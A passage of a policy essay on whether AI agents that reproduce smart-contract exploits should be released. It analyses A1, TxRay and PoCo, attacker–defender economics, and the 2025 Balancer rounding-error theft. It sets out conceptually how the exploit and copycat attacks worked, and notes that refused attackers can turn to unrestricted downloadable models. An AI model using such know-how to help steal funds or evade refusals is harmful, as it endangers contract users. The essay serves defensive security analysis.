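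Companies have released agent software too. Trail of Bits reported in its *2025 Year in Review* that it open-sourced Buttercup, its automated system for finding vulnerabilities, as soon as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. Buttercup had won the $3 million second prize. PentesterLab (2026) reported in July that the American bank Capital One had released VulnHunter, which guides Claude Code through finding, fixing and checking flaws.

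### Why A1's authors withdrew their plan

A1 is the clearest example of researchers changing their minds about release. According to The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), a draft of 8 July 2025 indicated that its two authors planned to release A1 as open source. When the outlet asked about the code, one of them, Liyi Zhou, replied that they had removed the statement and were "not yet sure whether it's the right move, given how powerful A1 is".

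He was also worried about the economics. Gervais and Zhou modelled what would happen if attackers and defenders both had A1 and each side won the race to a flaw half the time. Let ρ be the share of contracts with a flaw that A1 can exploit, V the money a thief could take, c the cost of a scan, and b the share of V that a defender receives as a reward for reporting the flaw. Then

attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV/2 − c

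defender's expected profit per scan = ρbV/2 − c.

If one contract in a thousand is exploitable and each scan costs $3, an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, and a defender when it is worth $60,000. The difference comes entirely from the defender's reward, which is 10% of the exploit's value. The attacker's advantage grows if both sides spend their proceeds on more scans, because a theft of $100,000 pays for about 33,000 scans, whereas the $10,000 reward for reporting the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou warn that if many people adopt tools like A1, attackers may come to dominate.

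This model treats defenders as outsiders who earn only rewards. A project that scans its own contract protects all of V, and if it scans before launch, it doesn't have to find flaws faster than a thief. If a thief would otherwise find any flaw that A1 can exploit, a $3 scan prevents an expected loss of ρV, so it is worthwhile for any contract that will hold more than $3,000. On these assumptions, project teams have as much reason to scan as thieves do, and they can scan first.

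Zhou told The Register that project teams should use tools like A1 to monitor their own contracts continuously. But they can't use A1 while it remains private. Teams with security engineers might build something similar, but smaller teams would have to wait for someone else to release a tool.

The best reason to withhold A1 is the large number of contracts already running. A new contract can be scanned before anyone puts money in it, but the owners of an old one may be unable to change its code. A sudden public release would let thieves search all the old contracts at once. Giving A1 to project teams first would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to decide who counted as a project team, and any team could leak the tool.

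Gervais and Zhou kept the A1 program private, but their paper describes its six tools and how the agent learns from failed attempts, and an appendix contains the full prompt. A skilled reader could build a similar system, so withholding the program mainly means that others must spend time building and testing their own.

### Limiting access to the model

Withholding A1 did not restrict the models it ran on, which other customers could use. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted the model itself. The Miami Herald reports that the company withheld it from wide release because of cybersecurity risks, and the large American firms in Mosk's study had early access to it from April 2026.

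Covering that April's cryptocurrency thefts, the Miami Herald found no evidence that the thieves had used Mythos. Researchers still expected criminals to obtain more powerful AI tools eventually. Niv Yehezkel, a security executive, said there may have been a limited number of elite hackers before AI, and the worry was that more people could now join them. On this view, a restriction gives defenders a head start but can't permanently keep the ability from criminals.

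A head start can be valuable, as the extra disclosures in Mosk's study suggest. But a company that gives access to selected defenders has to know who they are. Large software vendors are fairly easy to identify, but smart contract developers are much harder because they are often anonymous. Xiao, Killian and colleagues couldn't find anyone to warn about one of the two flaws they found. If a provider requires proof of identity, an anonymous developer will have to give up anonymity or do without the model.

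Selective access also leaves out people who could be harmed by an attack on somebody else. After one of the April thefts, investors withdrew about $9 billion in two days from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder the money but hadn't attacked. However good the service's own security was, its customers would have benefited if the robbed project had found its flaw before the thieves did.

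Companies can also release a model but limit what it will do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with access that ordinary users don't get, so the public version may be less helpful to an attacker than the test scores suggest. By contrast, when Gervais and Zhou modelled A1, they assumed the model was always available and had no content restrictions. Refusals can matter in practice, since they accounted for most of Claude 3.7's lower score in the AutoEG test. But an attacker whose request is refused can try a different model, including one that anyone can download.

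A1's results give a rough idea of what that attacker would have lost in mid-2025. OpenAI's o3-pro, available only through the company, reproduced 23 of the 36 past attacks in at least one of its two runs. Two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, together reproduced 12, also with two runs each. Without the best model, the attacker would have had about half as many exploits. But R1 cost at most about two cents a run, compared with $3.59 for o3-pro, so an attacker could have afforded many more attempts. Newer models have replaced all three, and the gap may now be quite different.

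### Does withholding the software help?

Withholding the agent software may not slow down attackers who can already use a capable model. One side of this argument holds that most of the capability comes from the model and that anyone can write the rest. Andersson and colleagues deliberately kept PoCo simple. It is a commercial coding agent with a few instructions and two extra tools, for compiling and testing contracts. Park and Gleason used an ordinary coding agent for their exploit tests. A determined programmer could quickly build something similar, probably with help from the same kind of agent.

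The other side argues that releasing tested software spares attackers work they might do badly or never finish. With the same model and tools, TxRay reproduced 17 of 20 attacks, while the simplest version reproduced only five. An attacker who received the full system would get those extra exploits without working out why the simplest version kept failing.

PoCo's tests also show a large effect, but they don't clearly favour either side. Andersson and colleagues compared PoCo with a fixed workflow in which the model first analysed the auditor's description and then wrote the PoC, with feedback from the compiler and tests. Across all three models, the workflow produced 22 PoCs that compiled and passed their own tests, while PoCo produced 50. The difference was starkest for GLM 4.6, a model anyone can download, which produced none with the workflow and at least ten with PoCo. Somebody who had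 tried only the workflow might have concluded that GLM 4.6 was useless for this task.

PoCo let the model search the whole project and choose its own next step, while the workflow let it read only the vulnerable file and the auditor's note. PoCo did better because of this freedom, not because it was more elaborate. The result shows that the software around the model matters a great deal, but the software needed here was easy to get because ordinary coding agents already offer the same freedom.

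TxRay's six-agent workflow would be harder to replace, but a reader could recover part of its benefit from the paper, which describes each agent's job and prints shortened versions of the instructions. The single agent with condensed instructions reproduced ten attacks. The remaining seven better indicate what the full program adds for somebody who already knows how it works.

VulnHunter also packages expert methods for others to reuse. It lists every input an attacker could control before it starts looking for flaws, and it tries to disprove each finding, steps a beginner might not know to take. PentesterLab praised this approach as more thoughtful than simply asking a model to find vulnerabilities, but noted that the public benchmark results were still limited. As organisations release more such programs, each private one gives its owners less of an advantage, and withholding it protects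 fewer people.

A beginner may not be able to use a program just because it has been released. Andersson and colleagues, who specialise in smart-contract security, couldn't run Quimera. Unfinished research code may therefore help novices much less than a polished tool would, though a novice could now ask a coding agent to get it working.

Withholding agent software probably does little to stop well-funded groups, which can build their own. It may delay attackers who have access to a good model but don't know how to organise its work. It may also delay small projects that need to check their contracts and can't afford an expert, so withholding the software is easier to defend when its developers offer these projects another way to get help.

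The delay may also be short. Wang and colleagues made their comparison with GPT-5.1, and a stronger model might do with a simple prompt what GPT-5.1 needed six agents to do. Researchers who keep such a system private could check this by rerunning the simple prompt on each major new model. Once the simple prompt performs as well as the full system, keeping the software secret protects little.

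## Where the precedent holds and where it fails

The 2008 research on patches is a useful guide to seed transactions only if the same argument works for both. The argument runs:

1. Somebody publishes an artefact for another purpose, and it reveals a vulnerability.
2. Automation shortens the path from the artefact to a working exploit.
3. Vulnerable systems remain for the exploit to attack.
4. Defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively.
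5. Therefore, defenders should treat anyone who has the artefact as armed.

Brumley and colleagues called the conservative estimate "a fundamental tenet of security". They left open what a patch reveals, how quickly someone can work that out, and what advantage it gives an attacker.

### Patches and transactions

A patch shows where the vendor changed the program, and often which check was missing, but it doesn't show anyone carrying out an attack. A seed transaction does, because the network's record of it, kept to track who owns what, includes the steps that moved the money.

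Automation shortened the work in both cases, to minutes for the five Microsoft patches and to a median of 59 minutes for TxRay's live attacks. But fast attacks don't prove that attackers are using automation. A reader commenting on *Patch obfuscation etc* wondered whether attackers had already begun generating exploits from patches. Microsoft had released a fix for a critical Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, and the reader listed three pieces of malware that used the flaw, with discovery dates of 24 October, 2 November and 24 November.

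The dates are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it. By the reader's own account, researchers studying malware had found the flaw a couple of weeks before the fix, so the first attackers may not have needed the patch. Anyone writing an exploit by hand had ten days to produce the second piece of malware and a month to produce the third.

Patches and transactions differ more in what they leave to attack. When a patch comes out, most copies of the program are still vulnerable, whereas a theft may already have emptied the contract it hit. Copying the attack then pays only if another contract has the same flaw and still holds money.

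Patches and blockchain transactions also differ in who gets access first. Brumley and colleagues worried that staggered downloads give a head start to whoever receives a patch first. Once a transaction is in a block, everyone can read it at the same time, so the head start goes to whoever understands it first.

### The Balancer attack

The attack on Balancer in November 2025 is a good test of the argument because other contracts shared the flaw and several security firms published detailed accounts.

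Balancer's pools hold several kinds of coin that people can exchange for one another. Before calculating a price, the contract multiplies each amount by an exchange rate and drops any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack in which the rate was about 1.058. The contract should have counted 17 of a coin's smallest units as 17.99 but counted them as 17, so the attacker paid too little. The difference is negligible on an ordinary trade, so the attacker first pushed a pool's balances down to almost nothing, where the lost fraction mattered, and then repeated the trade many times. The voucher contract also rounds in the customer's favour, which is a simpler version of this mistake.

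Wang and colleagues put the first malicious transactions at 07:46 UTC and the first correct explanation at 10:30, a delay of 2 hours and 44 minutes. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) includes a timeline from the security firm that found the cause. The table converts the timeline to UTC and adds events from Rekt News' *Balancer*, a long account by a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, and from Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025).

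| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 07:45 | Attacks begin | Certora |
| 08:15 | Certora notices and starts investigating | Certora |
| 08:39 | First copycat transaction | Rekt News |
| 10:12 | Press report that money is still leaving, with the cause unconfirmed | Bloomberg |
| 10:30 | Certora identifies the rounding error | Certora |
| 12:15 | Certora tells Balancer the cause | Certora |
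| 16:00 | Certora gives Balancer an initial analysis | Certora |

The timeline confirms the interval, but Certora's finding was still private when the interval ended at 10:30. Certora told Balancer an hour and three-quarters later, when Balancer got in touch. The timeline doesn't record when a correct explanation became public, but unless somebody else published one sooner, people running similar contracts waited longer than 2 hours and 44 minutes for it.

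In the meantime they could read wrong explanations. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork amid $128 million Balancer exploit* repeated an analysis in which the data firm Nansen blamed a faulty access check. The security firm Halborn, in its explainer, also blames access control, in the function that withdraws users' money from their accounts inside Balancer.

The attacker's method probably explains the mistake. According to BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025), the attacker split the theft into two transactions, probably to avoid detection. One exploited the rounding error without making an immediate profit, and the other withdrew the money. An analyst who started from the withdrawal would have seen a large sum leaving through a function unrelated to the rounding. TxRay explained this attack wrongly because its seed was the withdrawal, and the human analysts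 may have started there too.

Even a correct explanation would have come too late to save most of the money. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* that the attacker took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. Rekt News puts the time at just over an hour. The first public warning came nearly half an hour after the attack began. If TxRay had started then and worked at its median pace, it would have finished an explanation shortly before 09:00 and a PoC at about 09:15. That is an hour and a half before Certora, but more than half an hour after the first copycat.

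Some money did stay exposed for much longer. In *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, Xeonus and 0xDanko describe how Certora and Balancer moved $4.1 million out of older pools that were "at risk but not yet exploited". The blocks they use to decide who owned this money date the rescue to about nine days after the attack, which fits the 13 November publication of MEXC's *Balancer avoids $4.1M loss after discovering new attack vector* (2025).

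Brener and colleagues trace the rounding problem to this older type of pool, where it first appeared in July 2021. Yet MEXC's report calls the threat a new attack vector, which suggests that an unmodified copy of the original attack wouldn't have worked. For nine days, anybody could study the attack and try to adapt it, but nobody stole from these pools. Perhaps adapting it was difficult, or nobody had thought to look. Either way, an agent that could adapt an exploit within hours would have been valuable to attackers or defenders, whichever used it first.

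### What carries over

In the Balancer case, as in the patch research, the result depended on what someone chose to check. In 2008, the system could recognise an exploit only if its safety rule covered the harm. In 2022, Certora proved that Balancer's pools couldn't issue new shares without receiving assets, and that users' shares never exceeded the recorded total. Both proofs were sound, but neither rule covered rounding. Certora later named a rule that would have exposed the flaw: exchanging one coin for another and back should never leave the customer with more. An oracle for a reproduced exploit can have the same kind of gap. One that tested only for immediate profit would have missed the transaction in which the Balancer attacker did the real damage.

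The precedent also holds for the gap between a known flaw and a working attack. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) states that the firm had reported the same vulnerability in October 2021, in another type of Balancer pool. The firm rated it "undetermined severity" because it couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in the pools as configured at the time. An error of one unit, the smallest amount the contract can record, looks harmless until somebody finds the conditions that multiply it. Flake would have recognised the problem, since the auditors had something like a trigger but couldn't establish whether it led to an exploit.

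It also remains sound for designers to make the conservative assumption that strangers will copy an attack within the hour, and therefore to want defences that act without waiting for an explanation. Balancer's newer pools had an automatic system that suspended them within about 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt News, and ForkLog reports from Balancer's preliminary findings that they escaped heavy losses. Balancer could no longer pause the previous version's pools because the period for doing so had expired, and those pools lost the most. BlockSec says that Balancer's inability to stop trading allowed numerous copycat attacks.

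Speed can help attackers or defenders in both settings. In Wang and colleagues' live test, SwapNet is a better example of this than Balancer because TxRay's result was correct. On 25 January 2026 at 21:34 UTC, a security account reported an attack on the project SwapNet on the blockchain Base, with an estimated loss of $13.3 million. TxRay had a working PoC at 22:33. The first expert explanation followed at 02:21 the next morning, and at 02:52 another account reported an attack on SwapNet on two more blockchains, with losses of $16.8 million.

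Anyone with TxRay's PoC would have had more than four hours before the second alert to warn the project or steal from it. But the times are those of the alerts, and the second attack may have happened well before anyone reported it. The two loss estimates may also overlap. The case shows that an explanation can be ready while people are still reporting related attacks, but not that having it would have saved any money.

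### A clue compared with a completed attack

An expert described the Balancer flaw in writing four years before the attack, but the first copycat came only 53 minutes after it. This comparison is unusually direct but imperfect, because the description concerned a different kind of pool and potential thieves may never have read it. Still, it supports the idea that a completed attack helps other attackers far more than a clue does. A patch falls somewhere between the two, since it points to the flaw in the code but attackers must still work out how to exploit it.

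Agents probably give skilled attackers less uplift when they start from transactions, because a more revealing artefact also makes the job easier without an agent. The first copycat was at work nearly two hours before Certora identified the cause, so copying the attack evidently didn't require Certora's explanation. AMBCrypto, reporting on Balancer's full post-mortem, writes that "white hats", hackers who take money in order to return it, began front-running the attackers within minutes. On Berachain, a blockchain whose main exchange used Balancer's code, the operator of a trading bot ended up with about $12 million. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* reports that he called himself a white hat and offered to return it.

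Nobody has established whether any of these people used an LLM. Systems such as APE and STING could copy attacks in seconds without one, so an agent that takes an hour adds little for somebody who already runs such a system. But a beginner can't understand the public record, so an agent that turns it into working code supplies nearly everything they lacked.

Patch-based generation could also create new exploits. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five Microsoft flaws, so their system may have produced the first for each. When an agent is given a seed transaction, however, at least one thief already has a working exploit, so the agent can only increase the number of people who have it.

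The best reply is that a seed transaction is often less complete than it looks, and its author may want to mislead. A vendor may try to disguise a patch but still has to include the repair, whereas a thief can spread an attack over several transactions, hide the calculations, or leave out anything that would help a rival. BlockSec found that the Balancer attacker calculated the size of each trade from the state of the particular pool, partly on a private computer, and suspects that the attacker used a separate helper contract to make the attack harder to front-run.

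Accounts differ on whether that helper contract's full source code was public. Rekt News says it was, and that copycats had to change little more than two addresses. BlockSec identifies the function involved only by a numeric code and deduces the contract's origins from its error messages, which would be odd if the source were available. If Rekt News is right, copying the attack took little skill and an agent would have added little. Copying it would have taken more skill if only the compiled code was available, and an agent could then have made a bigger difference to people without that skill.

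### A repair compared with a loss

Anyone who receives a patch can install it to fix the flaw, but a transaction only records a loss, and the owners of similar contracts may be unable to change their code. This difference raises the estimate of uplift, because a slow system is still useful when its target can't be fixed. For example, a system could have taken an hour or even a week to produce an exploit for the older Balancer pools without being too late.

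But a patch protects only the people who install it. The worms Culp complained about struck machines up to a year after the vendor released the fix, so plenty of software stays vulnerable for longer than the $4.1 million did.

Blockchains also allow remedies that software vendors don't have. The issuers of some coins can cancel them after a theft. StakeWise, which issues one of the coins taken from Balancer, destroyed about $19 million of it in the thief's wallets, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. The computers that run Berachain halted the entire network while its developers prepared a change to recover users' money. AMBCrypto reports that, by Balancer's count, defenders protected or recovered $45.7 million of the $121.1 million stolen, or 38%.

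These remedies work only if somebody has unusual powers and uses them in time. On the Sonic blockchain, defenders froze $3.3 million, but CertiK found that the thief got around the freeze and moved the money elsewhere. Halting a network also stops everyone from using it, including people who had nothing to do with the attack.

The larger recoveries did not require anyone to reproduce the exploit. StakeWise needed to know which wallets held its coins, and Berachain needed to know that its exchange was losing money. So these remedies don't increase what defenders gain from an agent, but they do reduce what a thief can expect to keep, whether or not the thief used an agent.

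An agent is more valuable to defenders when nobody controls the contract, because the only remedy may then be to exploit it before an attacker does and return the money. A software vendor can use a working exploit to test a repair, but a white hat may need one to carry out the rescue. Withholding exploits can therefore harm defenders in a way that Culp didn't have to consider.

Before the attack, Balancer had adopted an agreement that let white hats earn 10% of whatever they saved, up to $1 million per rescue, if they returned all the money and proved their identity. Gervais and Zhou assumed the same share when they calculated that attackers could afford far more scans than defenders. Xeonus and 0xDanko list $3.86 million in recoveries by outsiders. These include three on the blockchain Arbitrum, worth about $49,000, whose rescuers gave up the reward by not identifying themselves. Some members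 of Balancer's forum objected that identity checks would discourage future rescues. Thieves don't have to prove their identity, so attackers and defenders with the same agent wouldn't have the same incentive to use it.

### Exact replay, uncertain target

An agent working from a seed transaction has one large advantage over the 2008 system because it can restore the exact conditions of the attack and test its exploit there any number of times. Brumley and colleagues had to cope with memory layouts that changed each time a program started. But an exploit can pass these tests even when there is nothing left to take. This difference lowers the estimate of uplift more than any other.

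Smart contracts are often copies of one another, so an old attack on a shared flaw can work against new targets for months. DL News counted at least 27 projects built on Balancer's code, many of them still vulnerable after the attack, and Rekt News cites a security firm that was still seeing copycat attacks a week later. Balancer is not unusual. Trail of Bits describes a rounding flaw that thieves used to empty Hundred Finance in 2023 and then used against several other projects, including Sonne Finance in one of the largest thefts of 2024. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* recounts a race to protect many contracts that had inherited a flaw from the same compiler, the program that turns source code into the form that runs on the blockchain.

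Having the same code isn't enough, however. According to Brener and colleagues, the Balancer attack also needed a pool that applied exchange rates as well as simple unit conversions, a way to push the pool's balances very low, and a platform that let traders settle their debts at the end of a long series of trades. A PoC that reused the original attacker's numbers would probably have failed on a pool with different balances, and about half of TxRay's PoCs contained such numbers.

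Roughly $21 million may have been left for latecomers, equivalent to about a sixth of the $128 million total. Rekt News traced $111 million of that total and attributed the remaining $17 million to copycats and unreported losses together. The estimate adds the $4.1 million rescued later. It is crude because some copycats struck before any agent could have finished and some exposed money may never have been counted. Still, it suggests that reproducing the attack could have affected a substantial amount of money, though far less than the headline loss.

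### A solver compared with a model

The 2008 system handled only patches that added a check, and its builders would have had to write new software to handle any other kind. A company that tested it then could have relied on the result for years. An LLM agent, however, can improve without any work on the agent itself, because its owner can replace the model, as the gains from GPT-5.2 to its successors showed. This raises the estimate of future uplift and means that any measurement goes out of date sooner.

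*Patch obfuscation etc* suggests a good reply, which is that the solver in the 2008 system could be replaced too. Flake was struck by how much the results depended on the solver, and expected better solvers to improve code analysis. Anyone could have put in a faster solver and reached some flaws that had been too complicated for the original system.

A faster solver would have improved only one stage. It wouldn't have helped to identify a patch that added no check, find a suitable starting input, or arrange a program's earlier events so that an attack became possible. A better model, by contrast, can help an agent at every stage that involves reading, planning or writing code.

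Better models also reduce the value of any particular system built on them. Even TxRay's simplest rival reproduced both SwapNet attacks, and as models improve, more attacks will probably become that easy to reproduce. The total uplift from AI would then keep growing while the uplift from obtaining TxRay shrank.

### How the differences combine

For an attacker who starts from a seed transaction, the differences affect separate parts of one calculation:

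chance of a further theft = chance of a working exploit × chance that a live target shares the flaw × chance of adapting the exploit in time.

Suppose an agent reproduces 85% of attacks, as TxRay did in its live test. Suppose also, with invented figures, that one attack in ten leaves a live target and that the agent adapts its exploit in time in half of those cases. It would then make a further theft possible after about 4% of attacks. A perfect agent would raise that only to 10%, because the other attacks leave no target. On the day a patch is released, the chance of finding a target is close to 100%, so better exploit generation increases the danger much more directly.

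TxRay's tests didn't measure how often a live target remains after an attack. That frequency would be better evidence of uplift than a few extra points on the reproduction rate. Researchers could estimate it by searching the blockchain, as it stood just after each past attack, for funded contracts with the same flaw. They would have to check that each contract also met the attack's other conditions, as the Balancer case shows.

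The number of people with an exploit also matters less for a pool than for ordinary software. A worm can spread to millions of machines, and several criminals can each profit from the same hacked computer, but once a thief has emptied a pool, other people with working exploits add no further loss. A forecast that multiplies the number of attackers by the usual damage would therefore be too high.

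Latecomers compete with each other and with white hats for whatever funds remain. If an agent gives everyone a proof-of-concept exploit at the same time, the result depends on who has already found the other vulnerable contracts and is prepared to act. Balancer's defenders had about nine days to reach the last $4.1 million, but they might have had only a few hours if thieves had used an agent that could adapt the attack.
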